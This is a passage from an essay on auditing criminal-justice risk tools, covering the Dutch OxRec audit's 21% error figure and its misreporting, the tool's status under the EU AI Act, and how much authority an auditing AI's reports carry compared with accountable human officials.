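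A list of every combination would also not be representative of people on probation. Half of its entries have any given yes-or-no characteristic, so half are women and half have a severe mental illness such as psychosis, which must be in the list because the inspectorate measured the effect of leaving it out. Most people on probation are men, and far fewer than half have psychosis. The software gives people with psychosis scores that are too low, so overrepresenting them may inflate the 21%. Other distortions may lower it.

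Suppose, as an invented example, that the software gives the wrong category for half of the combinations in one group and for 8.6% of the rest. If the error-prone group makes up 30% of the list, the software is wrong on 21% of the whole list (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 8.6%). The share of real cases it gets wrong depends on how common that group is in practice.

| Error-prone group's share of real cases | Wrong category | Wrong categories a year |
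|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | about 5,500 |
| 30% | 21% | about 9,100 |
| 60% | 33% | about 14,500 |

The service could replace these invented shares with real ones by counting how often each combination appears in its files. It could publish the counts without names, though it would have to group rare combinations that might identify someone. Anyone with the formula could then recalculate the figure.

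The inspectorate's standard of correctness is also open to question. It compared the software with the original model, which uses migration background, a variable the probation service had deliberately left out of the software. The coding faults made no difference for people who were detained for less than six months and didn't misuse drugs, so any wrong category in that group came from the missing variables. Some of the software's "errors" may therefore result only from leaving out migration background. Someone who agrees with the service's choice would want to compare the software with a model retrained without that variable.

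The 21% figure became less accurate as it spread. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reported 21% of combinations as about a quarter of the service's recommendations. At 43,500 reports a year, the rounding alone adds about 1,700 people. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reprinted the Dutch version, and Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) repeated the claim to a general audience. A member of parliament then asked the state secretary about the "quarter". In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), she went back to 21% but described it as a share of cases. The full audit does warn that nobody had examined in which cases the category was actually wrong.

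This is close to what Power feared, because the journalists and politicians seem to have relied on the auditor's authority without looking at the method. But the inspectorate had published the method, so a sceptical reader can find the problem and say what data would fix it. The main finding, that the formulas were swapped, also holds whatever the true percentage is. The probation service had strong reason to dispute that finding, but it corrected the formulas.

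### A ruling that nobody can recompute

No calculation can confirm the inspectorate's ruling that OxRec is an AI system under the EU's AI Act but the three tools for sexual offences are not. The probation service had objected that OxRec does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma and colleagues agree with the inspectorate on that point, because under the Act an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

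They are less sure that OxRec meets the Act's requirement of "inference", roughly the ability to work out how to turn inputs into outputs such as predictions. A statistical method learned the tool's weights from data, which supports the inspectorate's position. But people chose the variables and how they combine, whereas a neural network can find combinations by itself, such as a separate risk group of young people with many convictions. If the EU's Court of Justice sets a higher standard for inference, OxRec could fall outside the Act.

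Bijlsma and colleagues find the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools unconvincing. The inspectorate reasoned that people had devised the rules of those three. But according to its own annex, the developers gave points to the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending, so data shaped these rules too. The exception for rules made by people seems meant for simpler software, such as a filter that lists last month's customers.

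A broad reading of the Act could cover ordinary statistics that schools, lenders and doctors have used for decades, while a narrow one could exclude software that affects whether someone goes to prison, a use the Act explicitly treats as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the Court of Justice, but they think the inspectorate sounded too certain, given that others follow its lead. In March 2026 the chair of the Dutch data protection authority, responding to the audit, cited OxRec as an example of an AI system. If the authority adopts the inspectorate's ruling without checking it, two public bodies will appear to agree although only one has examined the question.

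The inspectorate published a table of the probation service's objections, which Bijlsma and colleagues drew on for their criticism. Readers can go through the arguments in such a table much as they can repeat a calculation, though they may reach a different conclusion.

### Leaving the last word to someone the public can remove

Somebody needs the authority to decide what a statute means and which kind of unfairness is worse, because more testing won't settle either question. Judges can interpret the statute, but choosing between measures of fairness is better left to a legislature or an elected official, because the choice is about values, and people who dislike it can vote for someone else.

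A clear decision also makes the auditor's job easier. The Dutch probation service is still studying whether OxRec's neighbourhood score discriminates. If parliament banned neighbourhood scores from risk tools, an auditor could check compliance by reading a list of thirteen inputs. Illinois has a similar rule for hiring: since January 2026, employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That rule leaves more room for dispute than a complete ban would, because someone has to decide when a zip code is a proxy.

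In New York, voters elect the state comptroller and are the final check on the office's audits. They can remove a comptroller who audits badly, but few will read an audit of a hiring law. Elections protect defendants even less. If a bail tool scores 1,000 people too high in a county with 500,000 voters, they make up at most 0.2% of the electorate, and a candidate who promises to lower their scores may lose more votes than those 1,000 people could add. Defendants therefore need rights they can enforce in court whatever the majority thinks.

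Elected officials also depend on auditors for their facts, as the Dutch exchange about a "quarter" of cases shows. A parliament can decide how many false alarms it will accept from a risk tool, but it relies on auditors to find out how many the tool produces.

### What an auditing AI should be allowed to report

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, the swapped formulas in OxRec went unnoticed for seven years, but recalculating a single score is enough to show that the software departs from the published formula.

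No single example can show that a tool is fair. An examiner has to choose a measure of fairness, obtain outcomes for thousands of people, and decide whether arrest records reflect what those people did. Two honest examiners could do all this and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. The tool may also be unfair to a group that nobody thought to test.

An AI's report that it found nothing wrong can be checked in principle, but checking it takes a lot of work. Suppose an auditing AI reads a court's 12,000 draft orders, flags 600 and passes the other 11,400. A human auditor wants a 95% chance of noticing if the AI is doing badly.

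| | Flagged drafts | Passed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to detect | 5% of the flags are wrong | One passed draft in 200 has a serious fault |
| Random sample needed | About 60 | About 600 |
| Time for each | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 5 hours | 200 hours |

Checking the drafts that the AI passed takes 40 times as long as checking its flags. A busy audit office will be tempted to do only the quicker check, and would then know that the AI's flags are sound but not how much it misses.

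An auditing AI should be free to report a fault if it attaches what a person needs to confirm the fault, such as the file, the expected output, the source for that expectation and the steps to repeat the test. A clerk or a simple program could then verify the fault before anyone acts on it. The AI could also report rates, such as the share of drafts with a wrong citation, if it lists the drafts it read and a person rechecks a random sample.

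The auditing AI should not have the power to certify that a tool is fair, lawful or fit for use. It can calculate the false positive rate for each group, but a named official should decide whether the difference is acceptable and sign the decision. That official may rely heavily on the AI's advice, and the advice may be better than the official's own judgment. But a defendant can demand the official's reasons and challenge them in court, and voters or a minister can replace an official who keeps deciding badly.

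The drawback of this rule is that an AI may notice a real problem it cannot demonstrate. For example, it might suspect that a drafting tool is harsher to tenants without lawyers but have too few comparable files to show it. The auditor should treat such a suspicion like an anonymous tip to the police, which can justify an investigation but not a conviction. In this case, the auditor could test the tool on pairs of files that differ only in whether the tenant has a lawyer.
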